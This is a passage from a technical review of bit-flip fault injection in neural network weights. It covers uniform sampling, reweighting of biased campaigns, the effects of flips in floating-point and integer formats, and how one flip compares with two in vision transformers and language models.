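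Fixing the number of flips is usually better at low rates, because most trials with random flipping contain no flip. Wen and colleagues ran ten trials per setting, with rates starting at 10⁻¹². One of their models has about 1.5 billion weights, which is 24 billion bits in a 16-bit format. At the lowest rate, the expected number of flips per trial, λ, is then 0.024, and there is a 79% chance that all ten trials contain no flip. Injecting one flip in every trial and multiplying the failure rate by λ gives much more information for the same effort.

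At high flip rates, it is hard to identify which flip caused a failure. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per bit. The model has about 85 million eligible 8-bit weights, so each trial had roughly 200,000 flips. In 26 of 500 trials, the model's text predictions became drastically worse. The researchers had to isolate faults from the failed trials and replay them one at a time, and they found that some single flips were enough to reproduce the collapse.

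Drawing a random number for each bit can also produce the wrong flip rate when the intended rate is very low. Single-precision random numbers between 0 and 1 often come in steps of 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the only one below 10⁻¹² is zero. Code that flips a bit whenever the number is below 10⁻¹² will then flip bits about 60,000 times too often. It is safer to draw the number of flips from the binomial distribution first and then choose that many different positions at random.

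### Converting between flips and stuck-at faults

Some studies inject permanent defects instead of transient soft errors. A stuck-at-0 cell always reads as 0, and a stuck-at-1 cell always reads as 1, whatever the software writes there. In *Emulating SDC-1 Hardware Faults Through Application Level Bit-Flip Injections in QNNs*, Perlo, Porsia and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers usually study transient and permanent faults separately. They propose a method for relating the two in quantized networks, which use low-precision numbers such as INT8. For weights in memory, simple arithmetic is enough to relate them.

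Each weight bit has two possible stuck-at faults, stuck-at-0 and stuck-at-1. The fault that matches the bit's stored value changes nothing, and the other has the same effect as a flip. Including both doubles the population to 2·W·b but leaves the number of harmful faults unchanged, so the stuck-at failure rate is exactly half the failure rate for flips. A failure rate of 2.93% for flips corresponds to about 1.47% for stuck-at faults.

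Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, tested every stuck-at fault in the weights of ResNet-20, an image classifier with 268,346 weights. This took 268,346 × 32 × 2 = 17,174,144 injections and about 37 days. Half of the injections left the weights unchanged, so flipping each bit once would have given the same information in 8,587,072 injections. Their overall failure rate therefore needs to be doubled before it is compared with a failure rate from bit flips.

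With two stuck-at faults, a quarter of the combinations change nothing, half act as one flip and a quarter act as two. The failure rate is therefore p₁/2 + p₂/4, where p₁ is the failure rate for one flip and p₂ is the rate for two flips in the same kind of pair as the stuck-at faults, such as two bits in one weight.

This holds only if the weights are read-only and the flip lasts for the whole trial. Activations change with every input, so a stuck cell corrupts only some of their values. Reloading the model removes a flip but not a stuck cell, so a stuck cell is more serious over a machine's lifetime, even though its failure rate per fault is lower.

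### Drawing a fault uniformly

Software stores weights in arrays called tensors, which can differ enormously in size. The simplest way to draw fairly is to ignore these boundaries and number all the weights from 0 to W−1. The following procedure covers the one-flip model and both two-flip models:

```
start[t] = number of weights in all tensors before tensor t
W = total number of weights
b = number of bits per weight

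for each of n trials:
    repeat:
        one flip:
            w = random integer from 0 to W-1
            i = random integer from 0 to b-1
            flips = {(w, i)}
        two flips, same weight:
            w = random integer from 0 to W-1
            i, j = two different random integers from 0 to b-1
            flips = {(w, i), (w, j)}
        two flips, anywhere:
            draw (w, i) and (v, j) as for one flip
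            draw again if they are the same bit
            flips = {(w, i), (v, j)}
    until this set of flips is new

    for each (w, i) in flips:
        t = the tensor that contains weight w
        stored_bits[t][w - start[t]] ^= 2^i

    try:
        run the network and record the flips and the outcome
    finally:
        repeat the same exclusive-or operations
```

The "finally" step restores the weights even if the run crashes, which is likely when a corrupted weight produces infinities. Comparing a checksum of all the weights with the original every few hundred trials will catch failed restorations. Restoring from a saved copy works equally well, but a program that saves only the weights it will flip must save them before the first flip. Otherwise, when both flips hit the same weight, it may save an already corrupted value.

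Rejecting repeated faults makes this sampling without replacement, which the usual sample-size formula assumes. Rejecting repeats makes little difference in practice, because drawing 16,538 single flips with replacement from ViT-Tiny's 177 million would produce about 0.8 repeats on average.

Some language models use one tensor for both the input embedding and the output layer, so a list of layers may include it twice although memory holds it once. Its faults would then be twice as likely to be drawn as others. If tensors have different numbers of bits per weight, a tensor's chance of receiving a single flip should be proportional to its number of bits, not its number of weights. It also helps to generate the faults in advance and save them to a file, as PyTorchALFI does, so that researchers can inject the same faults into protected and unprotected versions of a network.

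### Picking the tensor first

Picking a random tensor, then a random weight inside it, then a random bit does not draw faults uniformly when tensors differ in size, though a programmer might find it more natural. With T tensors, the probability of picking a particular weight in a tensor of size Wₜ is 1/(T·Wₜ) instead of 1/W, where W is the total number of weights. Weights in small tensors are therefore picked far too often.

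Bhaduri and colleagues' campaign had this bias, and the layout of ViT-Tiny shows how strong it can be. The model's standard layout has 5,526,346 weights in 152 tensors. Of these tensors, 101 are short lists of 10 to 768 numbers, mostly offsets and scaling factors. They hold only 0.56% of the weights but would receive about 66% of the injections. The smallest, a list of ten offsets in the output layer, would receive about 109 injections in a campaign of 16,538, whereas a uniform draw would hit it about once in 33 such campaigns.

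This campaign estimates the plain average of the tensors' failure rates, so a tensor with ten weights counts as much as one with 147,456. The published range of 2.60% to 3.27% is a valid confidence interval for that average, but not for the failure rate of a random bit flip. More injections would only narrow the interval for the same average.

The resulting error in the 2.93% estimate may still be modest. The network's twelve main blocks hold 97% of its weights, and Bhaduri and colleagues measured rates from 1.79% to 4.29% in separate campaigns on each block. Those campaigns were small, and if they also picked tensors first within each block, they have the same bias.

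Sun and colleagues pick a block, then a linear layer, then a weight, and describe the resulting location as uniformly distributed. Picking the block first keeps the draw uniform if all blocks are the same size, but the layers within a block can differ in size. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they tested, each block has seven linear layers, the smallest with 4.2 million weights and the largest with 58.7 million. If each layer has an equal chance of being picked, a weight in the smallest is 14 times as likely to be hit as one in the largest. Huang and colleagues likewise describe drawing a location within one part of an arbitrary block. In both studies, the draw is uniform only if the chance of picking each layer is proportional to its size. PyTorchALFI has an option to weight layers this way, which is necessary when estimating a rate for the whole network.

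The same mistake occurs in tests of ordinary programs, where it can cause a large error. Researchers often group faults that must have the same effect and test one from each group. For one program, Schirmeier and colleagues found that 40.9% of faults caused a failure when they counted each group once, but only 12.0% did when they weighted each group by its size.

### Repairing the estimate by reweighting

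A campaign that picked tensors first can often be repaired without any new injections, provided that the log shows which tensor each fault hit. The repair is to calculate a failure rate for each tensor and average these rates in proportion to size:

p̂ = Σ (Wₜ/W) · p̂ₜ

Equivalently, each injection in tensor t gets a weight of T·Wₜ/W, the probability it should have had divided by the probability it did have.

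Suppose a network has only two tensors. Tensor A has 384 weights and a failure rate of 11%, while tensor B has 444,864 weights and a failure rate of 2%. (These figures are close to what Bhaduri and colleagues found for ViT-Tiny's final normalization layer and its least vulnerable blocks.) A campaign of 2,000 injections that picks the tensor first would typically give:

| | Tensor A | Tensor B | Both |
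|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 384 | 444,864 | 445,248 |
| Injections | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Failures | 110 | 20 | 130 |
| Weight per injection | 0.0017 | 1.9983 | |
| Weighted failures | 0.19 | 39.97 | 40.16 |

The raw estimate is 130/2,000, or 6.5%. The reweighted estimate is 40.16/2,000, or 2.01%, which matches the true rate of the combined population. Tensor A caused most of the observed failures but contributes almost nothing to the reweighted estimate.

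Reweighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still less precise than one from uniform draws. Nearly all the information about this network comes from the 1,000 injections in tensor B, so the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 0.87 percentage points, compared with 0.61 for 2,000 uniform draws. The margin has to be computed from the separate tensors, as z times the square root of the sum of (Wₜ/W)² · p̂ₜ(1−p̂ₜ)/nₜ over all tensors, where nₜ is the number of injections in tensor t. If a tensor received no injections, reweighting can't supply its failure rate. Researchers who want a separate rate for every layer or bit position may sample unevenly on purpose, but they need the same reweighting to combine the results into one rate for the network.

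## What one flipped bit does to a weight and to the network

Under uniform sampling, every stored bit is equally likely to flip, but some bits matter far more than others. A few short formulas give a weight's new value after any one of its bits flips, and they predict most results of injection campaigns.

### The change in the weight

Flipping the sign bit turns w into −w.

For the mantissa, number the bits from 0 to M−1, where M is 23 in FP32, 10 in FP16 and 7 in BF16. Flipping bit i adds or subtracts 2^(i−M) in the "1.mantissa" part of the number:

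relative change = 2^(i−M) / 1.mantissa

Flipping a mantissa bit changes a weight by at most half its size, because the top mantissa bit contributes one half to 1.mantissa, which is never below 1.

Exponent bit j, counting from 0, is worth 2^j in the exponent field. Flipping it raises or lowers the power of two by that amount:

- new w = w × 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0
- new w = w × 2^(−2^j) if the bit was 1

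Elliott, Hoemmen and Mueller derive the same factor in *Model Driven Analysis of Faulty IEEE-754 Scalars* and work through it for 64-bit numbers. In FP32, flipping one of the eight exponent bits, from lowest to highest, multiplies or divides a weight by 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, 4 × 10⁹, 2 × 10¹⁹ or 3 × 10³⁸. The rule does not hold when the exponent field is all zeros or all ones, the two reserved values, before or after the flip. Flipping the top exponent bit turns zero into 2, and turns a weight of at least 1 but less than 2 into infinity or NaN.

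For 0.02 in FP32, the formulas give:

| Bit | Stored value | Effect of the flip | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 (sign) | 0 | changes the sign | −0.02 |
| 30 (top exponent bit) | 0 | × 2¹²⁸ | 6.8 × 10³⁶ |
| 29 | 1 | ÷ 2⁶⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 28 | 1 | ÷ 2³² | 4.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 27 | 1 | ÷ 2¹⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 26 | 1 | ÷ 2⁸ | 0.000078 |
| 25 | 0 | × 2⁴ | 0.32 |
| 24 | 0 | × 2² | 0.08 |
| 23 | 1 | ÷ 2 | 0.01 |
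| 22 (top mantissa bit) | 0 | + 2⁻⁷ | 0.0278 |
| 0 | 0 | + 2⁻²⁹ | 0.0200000014 |

Flipping bit k of an integer weight changes it by 2^k steps, each worth the layer's scale, so the size of the change does not depend on the weight, as it does in floating point. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) describes integer errors as additive and exponent errors as multiplicative. With a scale of 0.001, the most one flip can change an INT8 weight is 0.128, about the size of the largest weight the format can hold.

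| Format | Bit | Effect of the flip | 0.02 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 30 | × 2¹²⁸ | 6.8 × 10³⁶ |
| BF16 | 14 | × 2¹²⁸ | 6.8 × 10³⁶ |
| FP16 | 14 | × 2¹⁶ | 1,311 |
| INT8 | 7 (sign) | − 128 steps | −0.108 |
| INT8 | 6 | + 64 steps | 0.084 |

### Why the top exponent bit is usually 0

In FP32, the top exponent bit is worth 128 and the bias is 127. If the bit is 1, the exponent after subtracting the bias is at least 128 − 127 = 1, so the number's magnitude is at least 2, whereas it is below 2 if the bit is 0. FP16 has the same threshold because its top exponent bit is worth 16 and its bias is 15.

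Trained weights rarely reach a magnitude of 2. A unit often adds up hundreds or thousands of products, so large weights would make its output unmanageably large. In *UniCASE*, Hassan and Rehman (2026) measured the weights of three image classifiers and found a bell-shaped distribution around zero, with almost no variation in the most significant exponent bits. The FP32 exponent field starts with 0111 for any magnitude from 2⁻¹⁵ (about 0.00003) up to 2, and with 1000 from 2 up to 131,072.

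A weight below 2 in magnitude stays below 2 after a single flip unless the flip hits its top exponent bit. So only one of the 32 bits in an ordinary FP32 weight can make it huge. When Elliott and colleagues flipped bits in dot products of normalized vectors, the absolute error was similarly either less than one or very large.

For a weight of 2 or more, the pattern reverses. Flipping the top exponent bit shrinks the weight to almost zero, while flipping bit 27, 28 or 29 can multiply it by 65,536 or more. Bires and colleagues injected 65,536 faults at each of two bit positions in one layer's activations. Flipping the same bit barely affected accuracy for some original values and destroyed it for others. They report that the effect of a flip in a weight also depends on the original value.

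### What happened in two vision transformers

If only the top exponent bit can make a weight huge, roughly one random flip in 32 should be disastrous and nearly all the others harmless. Bhaduri and colleagues found almost exactly that. They trained ViT-Tiny to sort satellite images into ten types of land use, which it did with 97.9% accuracy. Their 16,538 injections gave the failure rate already mentioned, 2.93% ± 0.34 points at 99% confidence, with some bias from picking the tensor first. The failures break down as follows:

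| Outcome | Trials | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Infinities or NaNs | 98 | 20.2% |
| Accuracy below 20% | 352 | 72.6% |
| Accuracy between 20% and 50% | 15 | 3.1% |
| Smaller drop, but beyond the tolerance | 20 | 4.1% |

The paper calls the first two rows catastrophic, and they make up 92.8% of the 485 failures. Random guessing among ten classes would give about 10% accuracy, so most of the failing networks had become nearly useless.

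In a separate campaign, the researchers fixed the bit position and varied the weight. They repeated both campaigns on ViT-Small, which has 21.7 million weights, using everyday photographs in 100 classes.

| Bits | ViT-Tiny: failures / tests | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0–22 (mantissa) | 0 / 115 | 0 / 4,600 |
| 23–29 (lower exponent bits) | 8 / 1,421, or 0.56% | 0% to 3.13%, depending on the bit |
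| 30 (top exponent bit) | 449 / 514, or 87.35% | 87.73% of 888 tests |
| 31 (sign) | 0 / 5 | 0 / 200 |

These results provide a check on the overall failure rate. A random flip hits bit 30 one time in 32, so bit 30 alone should give a failure rate of 0.8735 / 32, or 2.73%. The seven lower exponent bits add 7 × 0.0056 / 32, or 0.12%. The calculated total is 2.85%, close to the measured 2.93%, and bit 30 accounts for about 96% of the calculated total. The paper also reports that bit 30 caused 98.2% of the failures in the fixed-bit campaign, but that figure partly reflects how many tests each bit received.

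On ViT-Small, the overall failure rate was 3.18% ± 0.35 points at 99% confidence, and 95.3% of failures were catastrophic. Counting only bit-30 flips gives a predicted rate of 2.74%. The larger ViT-Small campaign is also better evidence that mantissa and sign flips are harmless. On ViT-Tiny, none of the sign-bit tests caused a failure, but there were only five, too few to rule out much.

About one in eight bit-30 flips caused no failure. One likely reason is GELU, a function inside each block that turns large negative inputs into roughly zero. If a flip makes an offset hugely negative just before GELU, it only switches off one unit.

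The lower exponent bits are harder to rank. Bhaduri and colleagues describe a failure rate that rises steadily towards the more significant bits, but on ViT-Small the highest rate was 3.13%, for bit 26, compared with 1.71% to 2.28% for bits 27 to 29. With 351 tests per bit, chance could explain the difference. Another possible explanation, based on the formulas, is that flipping any of bits 27 to 29 sets a typical weight to almost zero, whereas flipping bit 26 multiplies many weights smaller than 1/128 by 256.

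In language models, corruption also peaks at bit 30, even when the fault is not in a stored weight. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the results of individual GPU instructions, with 500 faults per bit position. Flipping bit 30 silently corrupted the output in 23.4% of runs on GPT-2 and 24.2% on Llama 3.2, while flips in bits 16 to 28 did so in roughly 1% or fewer. In one traced case, a flip changed a register's value from 0.2 to about 7 × 10³⁷. (The paper gives 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is the factor by which the value was multiplied.) The bit-30 rates are well below the 87% for ViT weights, partly because an instruction fault corrupts only one calculation.

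The evidence on the sign bit is less consistent. Chai and colleagues found it much less harmful than bit 30, in line with the ViT results, but Hassan and Rehman put it in their most critical group, where faults reduced accuracy by up to 80%. That figure may not apply to the sign bit, because they tested their own compressed 16-bit format and the group also includes a bit that represents the top of the exponent.

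In *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) combine protection of the exponent bits with a form of extra training. They report an improvement of 36.35 points in GPT-2's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), but this doesn't show the effect of exponent protection alone.

### How a corrupted weight spreads

A large value in one weight matters because of how a network uses it. A linear layer in a language model multiplies a matrix of activations x, with one row per token (a word or part of a word), by a matrix of weights W:

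y[t, b] = Σₐ x[t, a] · W[a, b]

Suppose a flip adds Δ to the single weight W[a, b]. Then y[t, b] changes by x[t, a] · Δ for every token t. Column b of the output is now wrong wherever x[t, a] is not zero, and the other columns are still correct. If the next layer multiplies this output by its own weights V, then:

change in z[t, k] = x[t, a] · Δ · V[b, k]

Here k runs over all the columns, so the error has reached the whole matrix after two layers.

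Sun and colleagues flipped the most significant bit of one weight in block 10 of a language model. The error filled one column of that layer's output, then the entire output of the next layer. When they instead flipped a bit in a computed value, the error first spread along one row, which belongs to a single token, and the next normalization step masked it.

Normalization rescales each token's values to a standard size, but it can't repair a weight fault if the error is large enough. When the error is much larger than everything else, each affected row of z is close to a multiple of the same row of V. After rescaling, those tokens are almost identical except for their sign, and most of the information about the text is lost.

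In FP32 and BF16, normalization can also produce zeros. It squares the values, and the square of 10³⁶ is too large for either format, so the calculation divides by infinity. An image classifier could then give the same answer for every image, which would fit the 352 ViT-Tiny failures in which accuracy fell below 20% without any infinities or NaNs in the results.

Sun and colleagues divide wrong answers into distorted text, such as repeated or meaningless tokens, and fluent text with a subtle mistake. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 13.28% of outputs were distorted after memory faults, compared with about 1% after computation faults. Each memory fault flipped two bits in the same weight, and the output was never distorted when the higher of the two was a mantissa bit.

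### Number formats and quantization

Sun and colleagues also compared versions of the language model Qwen2.5-7B. After memory faults, the versions quantized to 4 and 8 bits with the GPTQ method kept nearly 100% of their fault-free accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, and the BF16 version did worse. Among the floating-point formats, FP16 was the most resilient and BF16 the least. Huang and colleagues, who used single flips, rank the formats in the same order, from most to least resilient: quantized integers, FP16, FP32, BF16.

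FP16 does better because flipping its top exponent bit multiplies a weight by 65,536, compared with 3 × 10³⁸ in BF16 and FP32. Both papers attribute BF16's poor results to its wide exponent, but that doesn't explain why it does worse than FP32, which also has eight exponent bits. A random flip hits the top exponent bit once in 16 times in BF16 and once in 32 times in FP32, so the failure rate per flip should be about twice as high in BF16. At the same bit error rate, though, a BF16 network has half as many flips. Since both formats have one top exponent bit per weight, the two versions of the network should fail about equally often over a year.

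Floating-point and integer formats also differed in physical experiments. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) describes firing an electromagnetic pulse at a device that held a network's weights. The range of the weights grew by a factor of about 10³⁹ in FP32 and 10⁶ in FP16, while the quantization scale kept INT8 and INT4 weights within bounds. The pulse was a deliberate attack that corrupted many weights at once, so the experiment confirms how extreme the values can get but not how often single random flips cause failures.

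Bacellar and colleagues argue from their formulas that lower precision makes a network more robust, but most of the benefit comes from having no exponent, and going from 8 bits to 4 adds little or nothing. For a B-bit integer, the squares of the place values add up to (4^B − 1)/3, which is 21,845 for 8 bits and 85 for 4 bits. These sums are in squared quantization steps, and a 4-bit format needs larger steps to cover the same range. If the largest weight is 0.127, the step is 0.001 in INT8 and about 0.018 in INT4. The typical (root-mean-square) change from one random flip is then 0.052 in INT8 and 0.084 in INT4.

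Bacellar and colleagues analyse one weak point of quantized models, the scale and zero point that many weights share. The scale is usually a floating-point number, and a flip in its top exponent bit corrupts every weight that depends on it. Such a flip is rare when a whole layer shares one scale. In a layer of 147,456 INT8 weights with a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit zero point, about one bit in 29,500 belongs to the scale or zero point. Many 4-bit models instead have a separate scale for every 128 weights. With a 16-bit scale and a 4-bit zero point, nearly 4% of the bits are shared, and one in 532 is the top exponent bit of a scale. A campaign that flips bits only in the integer weights will miss these faults and make the model look safer than it is.

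Quantization can also lower accuracy when no fault occurs. Huang and colleagues switched one type of layer in the language model Phi to INT8 and injected faults into activations. Accuracy on ARC rose from 81.76% to 83.01% with a fault but fell from 85.20% to 84.39% without one. On those figures, the change improves average accuracy only if faults occur during more than 39% of answers. Quantization is therefore hard to justify for fault tolerance alone, though most people quantize models to save memory and gain the resilience as a side effect.

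### Layers, tasks and model size

In the final normalization layer of ViT-Tiny, bits other than bit 30 must also cause failures. Bit 30 alone could account for a failure rate of at most 1/32, or 3.1%, in any group of FP32 weights, but Bhaduri and colleagues measured 11.11% in this layer, with a 95% interval from 7.43% to 14.80%, and 8.62% in a second campaign. They point out that the layer's scaling factors affect every token and that no later block can absorb the error. The size of the factors may matter too, since any factor of 2 or more has several bits that can make it enormous when flipped.

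Differences between the twelve main blocks are less convincing. The researchers consider blocks 2 to 5 the most vulnerable, but each block had about 280 tests, with 5 failures in the best blocks and 12 in the worst, and chance could produce that spread. In language models, Huang and colleagues instead found that the last three or four blocks were the most vulnerable. On ARC, faults in Phi's first 29 blocks left accuracy between 81.26% and 82.21%, and faults in its last three lowered it to between 80.16% and 80.39%. Those were activation faults during the first generated word, so they don't directly contradict the ViT results.

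The two studies agree more closely about which part of a block is fragile. Each block has a feed-forward part that expands the data to more dimensions and then compresses it. In block 2 of ViT-Tiny, the compressing layer had a failure rate of 6.71%, compared with 1.83% for the expanding layer. Huang and colleagues also found the compressing layer to be the weakest part of the final block in all three of their language models. Bhaduri and colleagues attribute this weakness to the layer writing straight into the running total that all later blocks read. Huang and colleagues think that compression concentrates the error. Because the same layer compresses the data and writes to the running total, these results can't separate the two explanations.

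The studies disagree about whether weight faults do less harm in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Huang and colleagues found that faults lowered accuracy on ARC by 0.66 points in a mixture-of-experts model and by 1.38 points in a conventional one, because many faults land in experts that the model doesn't use. Sun and colleagues found mixture-of-experts models slightly more vulnerable on multiple-choice tests, including ARC, and more robust when generating text. They argue that a prompt has so many tokens that some reach a faulty expert anyway, and that the error then changes which experts later blocks use. The question remains open because the effects are small and the studies tested different models and different numbers of flips.

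Faults generally reduce performance more on tasks that require longer answers. Sun and colleagues found an average loss of 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks and 3.2% on generative ones across their memory and computation faults. The largest loss was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B with memory faults on GSM8K. Chai and colleagues instead found GSM8K relatively robust, and summarization and language modelling the most fragile. However, they injected faults into instructions and tested only individual examples that the model already handled correctly, so Sun and colleagues' results are the better guide for weight faults.

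The failure rate per flip seems to depend little on model size. Sun and colleagues found no clear trend between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights, and the two vision transformers had nearly the same rate despite a fourfold difference in size. Chai and colleagues found that larger models masked more instruction faults overall, but the effect on accuracy varied by task and model family. The lack of a trend makes sense for stored weights because the top exponent bit takes up the same share of memory in small and large networks.

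## What a second flip adds

A second random flip should roughly double the failure rate, because most single flips are harmless and the second is another chance to hit one of the few bits that cause a failure. This rule has exceptions when both flips land in the same weight, and it fails for ordinary programs, where extra flips often cause crashes instead of wrong outputs.

### The doubling rule

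Let p be the failure rate for one flip. If two flips land in separate weights and act independently, both are harmless with probability (1−p)². The failure rate for the pair is then:

p₂ = 1 − (1−p)² = 2p − p²

For ViT-Tiny, where Bhaduri and colleagues measured p as 2.93%, this gives 5.77%, or 1.97 times the one-flip rate. The ratio is slightly below 2 because some pairs contain two harmful flips but count as only one failure. The shortfall grows with p. Two flips give 36% if p is 20%, and 75% if p is 50%.

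Independence can break down in two ways, which add two terms to the formula:

p₂ = 2p − p² + c − r

Here c is the share of pairs that cause a failure although neither flip would alone, and r is the share that cause no failure although at least one of the flips would alone. Both are probably small when the flips hit different weights. In the ViT-Tiny campaign, 234 of 16,538 single flips (1.4%) lowered accuracy slightly without counting as failures. Even if every pair of such flips caused a failure, c would be only 0.02%. A second flip in another weight could prevent a failure only by cancelling or blocking the first error, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

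Experiments with many flips also suggest that harmless flips rarely combine to cause damage. Ko and colleagues injected random flips into the BF16 weights and activations of several networks. Flips in sign and mantissa bits had little effect on accuracy until the bit error rate reached 10⁻⁵, but flips in exponent bits caused catastrophic failures at rates as low as 10⁻¹².

At a bit-flip rate of 10⁻¹², their language-model trials had 0.15 flips on average, and 1 of 100 trials collapsed. One flip in 16 hits the top exponent bit of a BF16 number, so the roughly 15 flips across 100 trials should include about one such hit. The result is consistent with that bit alone causing the collapses, though a single collapse is weak evidence of a rate.

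For two flips in the same weight, the top exponent bit gives the doubling directly. A weight of b bits has b(b−1)/2 pairs of bits, and b−1 of them include the top exponent bit. The chance of hitting it is therefore 2/b, exactly twice the 1/b for one flip:

| Format | One flip | Two flips, same weight |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1/32 = 3.1% | 31/496 = 6.3% |
| FP16 or BF16 | 1/16 = 6.3% | 15/120 = 12.5% |

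A floating-point weight whose top exponent bit is 0 stays below 2 in magnitude, however many of its other bits flip. In FP32, for example, flipping bits 24 and 25 of 0.02 multiplies it by 4 and by 16, which gives only 1.28. On ViT-Tiny, the top exponent bit (bit 30) alone should account for a failure rate of 2.73% with one flip, and therefore twice that, 5.46%, with two flips in the same weight.

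The average loss of accuracy should follow the same rule. If a few harmful flips cause nearly all of the loss, hitting them twice as often doubles the average, even though each failed run is no worse than before.

### When two flips in one weight interact

In FP32, the weight 0.6 has the exponent field 01111110. Flipping bit 30 changes the field to 11111110 and the weight to about 2 × 10³⁸. Flipping bit 23 alone doubles the weight to 1.2. Flipping both fills the exponent field with ones, which makes the weight NaN.

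The same thing happens to any weight with exactly one 0 among its seven lower exponent bits if the second flip hits that 0, except that a weight that is an exact power of two becomes infinity. For weights between 0.25 and 0.5, for example, the two flipped bits are 30 and 24.

A NaN can cause a failure where a huge number would not, because zero times NaN is NaN, while zero times a huge number is zero. GELU also passes a NaN on, although it outputs roughly zero for a large negative value. This interaction could add only about 0.03 percentage points to the failure rate on ViT-Tiny, because it affects at most one pair in 496 and about seven in eight bit-30 flips caused a failure anyway.

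A second exponent flip can't bring an FP32 weight back to normal size after a flip in bit 30 has made it huge. The largest reduction comes from flipping bit 29, which divides the weight by 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. A weight that started at 0.6 still ends up at about 10¹⁹. For any starting weight from 0.00003 up to 2, the result is at least 5 × 10¹⁴. BF16 has the same exponent field, so the same limits apply.

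The rare weights of 2 or more are an exception. Flipping bit 29 of 3.0 gives about 5.5 × 10¹⁹, and flipping bit 30 as well reduces it to almost zero.

FP16 has a shorter exponent, so a second flip can undo much more of the damage. In the table, bit 14 of the FP16 weight 0.02 has flipped, either alone or with one other bit:

| Bits flipped | Exponent field | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 11001 | 1,311 |
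| 14 and 15 (sign) | 11001 | −1,311 |
| 14 and 13 | 10001 | 5.12 |
| 14 and 12 | 11101 | 20,976 |
| 14 and 11 | 11011 | 5,244 |
| 14 and 10 | 11000 | 655.5 |
| 14 and 9 (top mantissa bit) | 11001 | 1,823 |

Flipping bit 14 multiplies the weight by 65,536 and flipping bit 13 divides it by 256, so flipping both leaves it at 5.12, which is 256 times the original. None of the published experiments discussed here tests this pair separately to show whether a network tolerates it. If a network does, 14 of the 120 pairs are harmful instead of 15, and two flips are 1.87 times as likely to cause harm as one, instead of twice as likely.

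The outcome also depends on the stored value, as Bires and colleagues found for single flips. In FP16, bit 13 is 1 only for weights of at least 1/128, or about 0.0078. It is 0 for a weight of 0.005, so flipping it in addition to bit 14 makes the error worse. Flipping bit 14 alone turns 0.005 into about 328, while flipping both bits turns it into NaN.

This interaction matters more if the two flips are always adjacent, as they often are when one particle upsets neighbouring cells. A 16-bit weight has 15 adjacent pairs, and two of them include bit 14 (bits 15 and 14, and bits 14 and 13). If the second pair is harmless in FP16, only one pair in 15 is harmful, or 6.7%, compared with 6.3% for a single flip. For many FP16 weights, an adjacent second flip might therefore barely increase the chance of harm. In BF16, where both pairs are harmful, the share would be 13.3%.

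Mubarik, Mohan Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, tested adjacent flips in 16 models, including language models, image generators and image classifiers. They mostly corrupted attention scores and other computed values, not weights, and their harshest test flipped the same bit position in every number of the targeted array. They then counted how many of the lowest mantissa bits could flip before quality fell below a set limit, such as a one-point loss of accuracy. The table shows the count for the most sensitive model in each format:

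| Format | One flip | Two adjacent flips | Three adjacent flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 6 | at least 5 | at least 4 |
| BF16 | 4 | at least 3 | at least 2 |
| FP32 | 15 | at least 14 | at least 13 |

Each additional flip removes at most one safe position, when the group extends past the boundary. Mubarik and colleagues conclude that a group of adjacent flips has about the same effect as one flip at its highest position. This is true of mantissa bits because the lower of two adjacent bits is worth half as much as the upper, so flipping both changes the number by 0.5 to 1.5 times as much as flipping the upper bit alone. The conclusion doesn't hold for bits 14 and 13 in FP16, where flipping the lower bit can undo most of the damage. It also doesn't hold when the group includes the sign bit, which is the highest position but does less harm than the exponent bit beside it.

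No single bit is catastrophic in INT8, so the size of the change is more informative than the chance of hitting a particular bit. With a scale of 0.001, flipping the sign bit of 0.02 gives −0.108, while flipping bit 6 as well gives −0.044. For small weights, these two flips always change the value in opposite directions. Over all pairs of bits, the typical (root-mean-square) change to 0.02 is 0.069, compared with 0.052 for one flip. The mean squared change is 1.7 times as large, slightly less than double.

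### One flip and two in the same language model

Huang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of one and two flips in stored weights. They tested Microsoft's language model Phi-3.5-mini, with FP16 weights, on 13 benchmarks covering reasoning, languages, mathematics and code. They injected the faults while the model was processing the prompt. Mean accuracy was 63.97% with one flip and 61.92% with two random flips in the same weight.

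They describe this as slightly lower resilience, and a drop of 2.05 points does look small. But the doubling rule concerns the loss relative to a run without faults. The comparison omits the fault-free mean, but averaging the 13 fault-free accuracies in the paper's main results gives 65.54%. (The one-flip accuracies in the same results average 63.97%, which confirms that both figures cover the same tests.) The losses can then be calculated:

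| | Mean accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 65.54% | |
| One flip | 63.97% | 1.57 |
| Two flips, same weight | 61.92% | 3.62 |

The second flip multiplied the loss by about 2.3, somewhat more than the factor of 2 the rule predicts. The paper gives no confidence interval for either mean, so chance could explain the difference. If the true one-flip mean were 63.73%, a quarter of a point lower than reported, the ratio would be exactly 2. Individual benchmarks can move by more than that. On HumanEval, Phi's accuracy fell from 54.27% to 50.61% with one flip, a difference of six of the test's 164 problems.

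A ratio above 2 would also be plausible in FP16. A bit-14 flip turns 0.02 into 1,311, which some networks may survive, and a second flip in bit 12 makes it 16 times larger. FP32 leaves less room for this effect because a bit-30 flip alone already causes such a large change. The FP16 rescue by bit 13 lowers the ratio, and the two effects can't be separated using the published averages.

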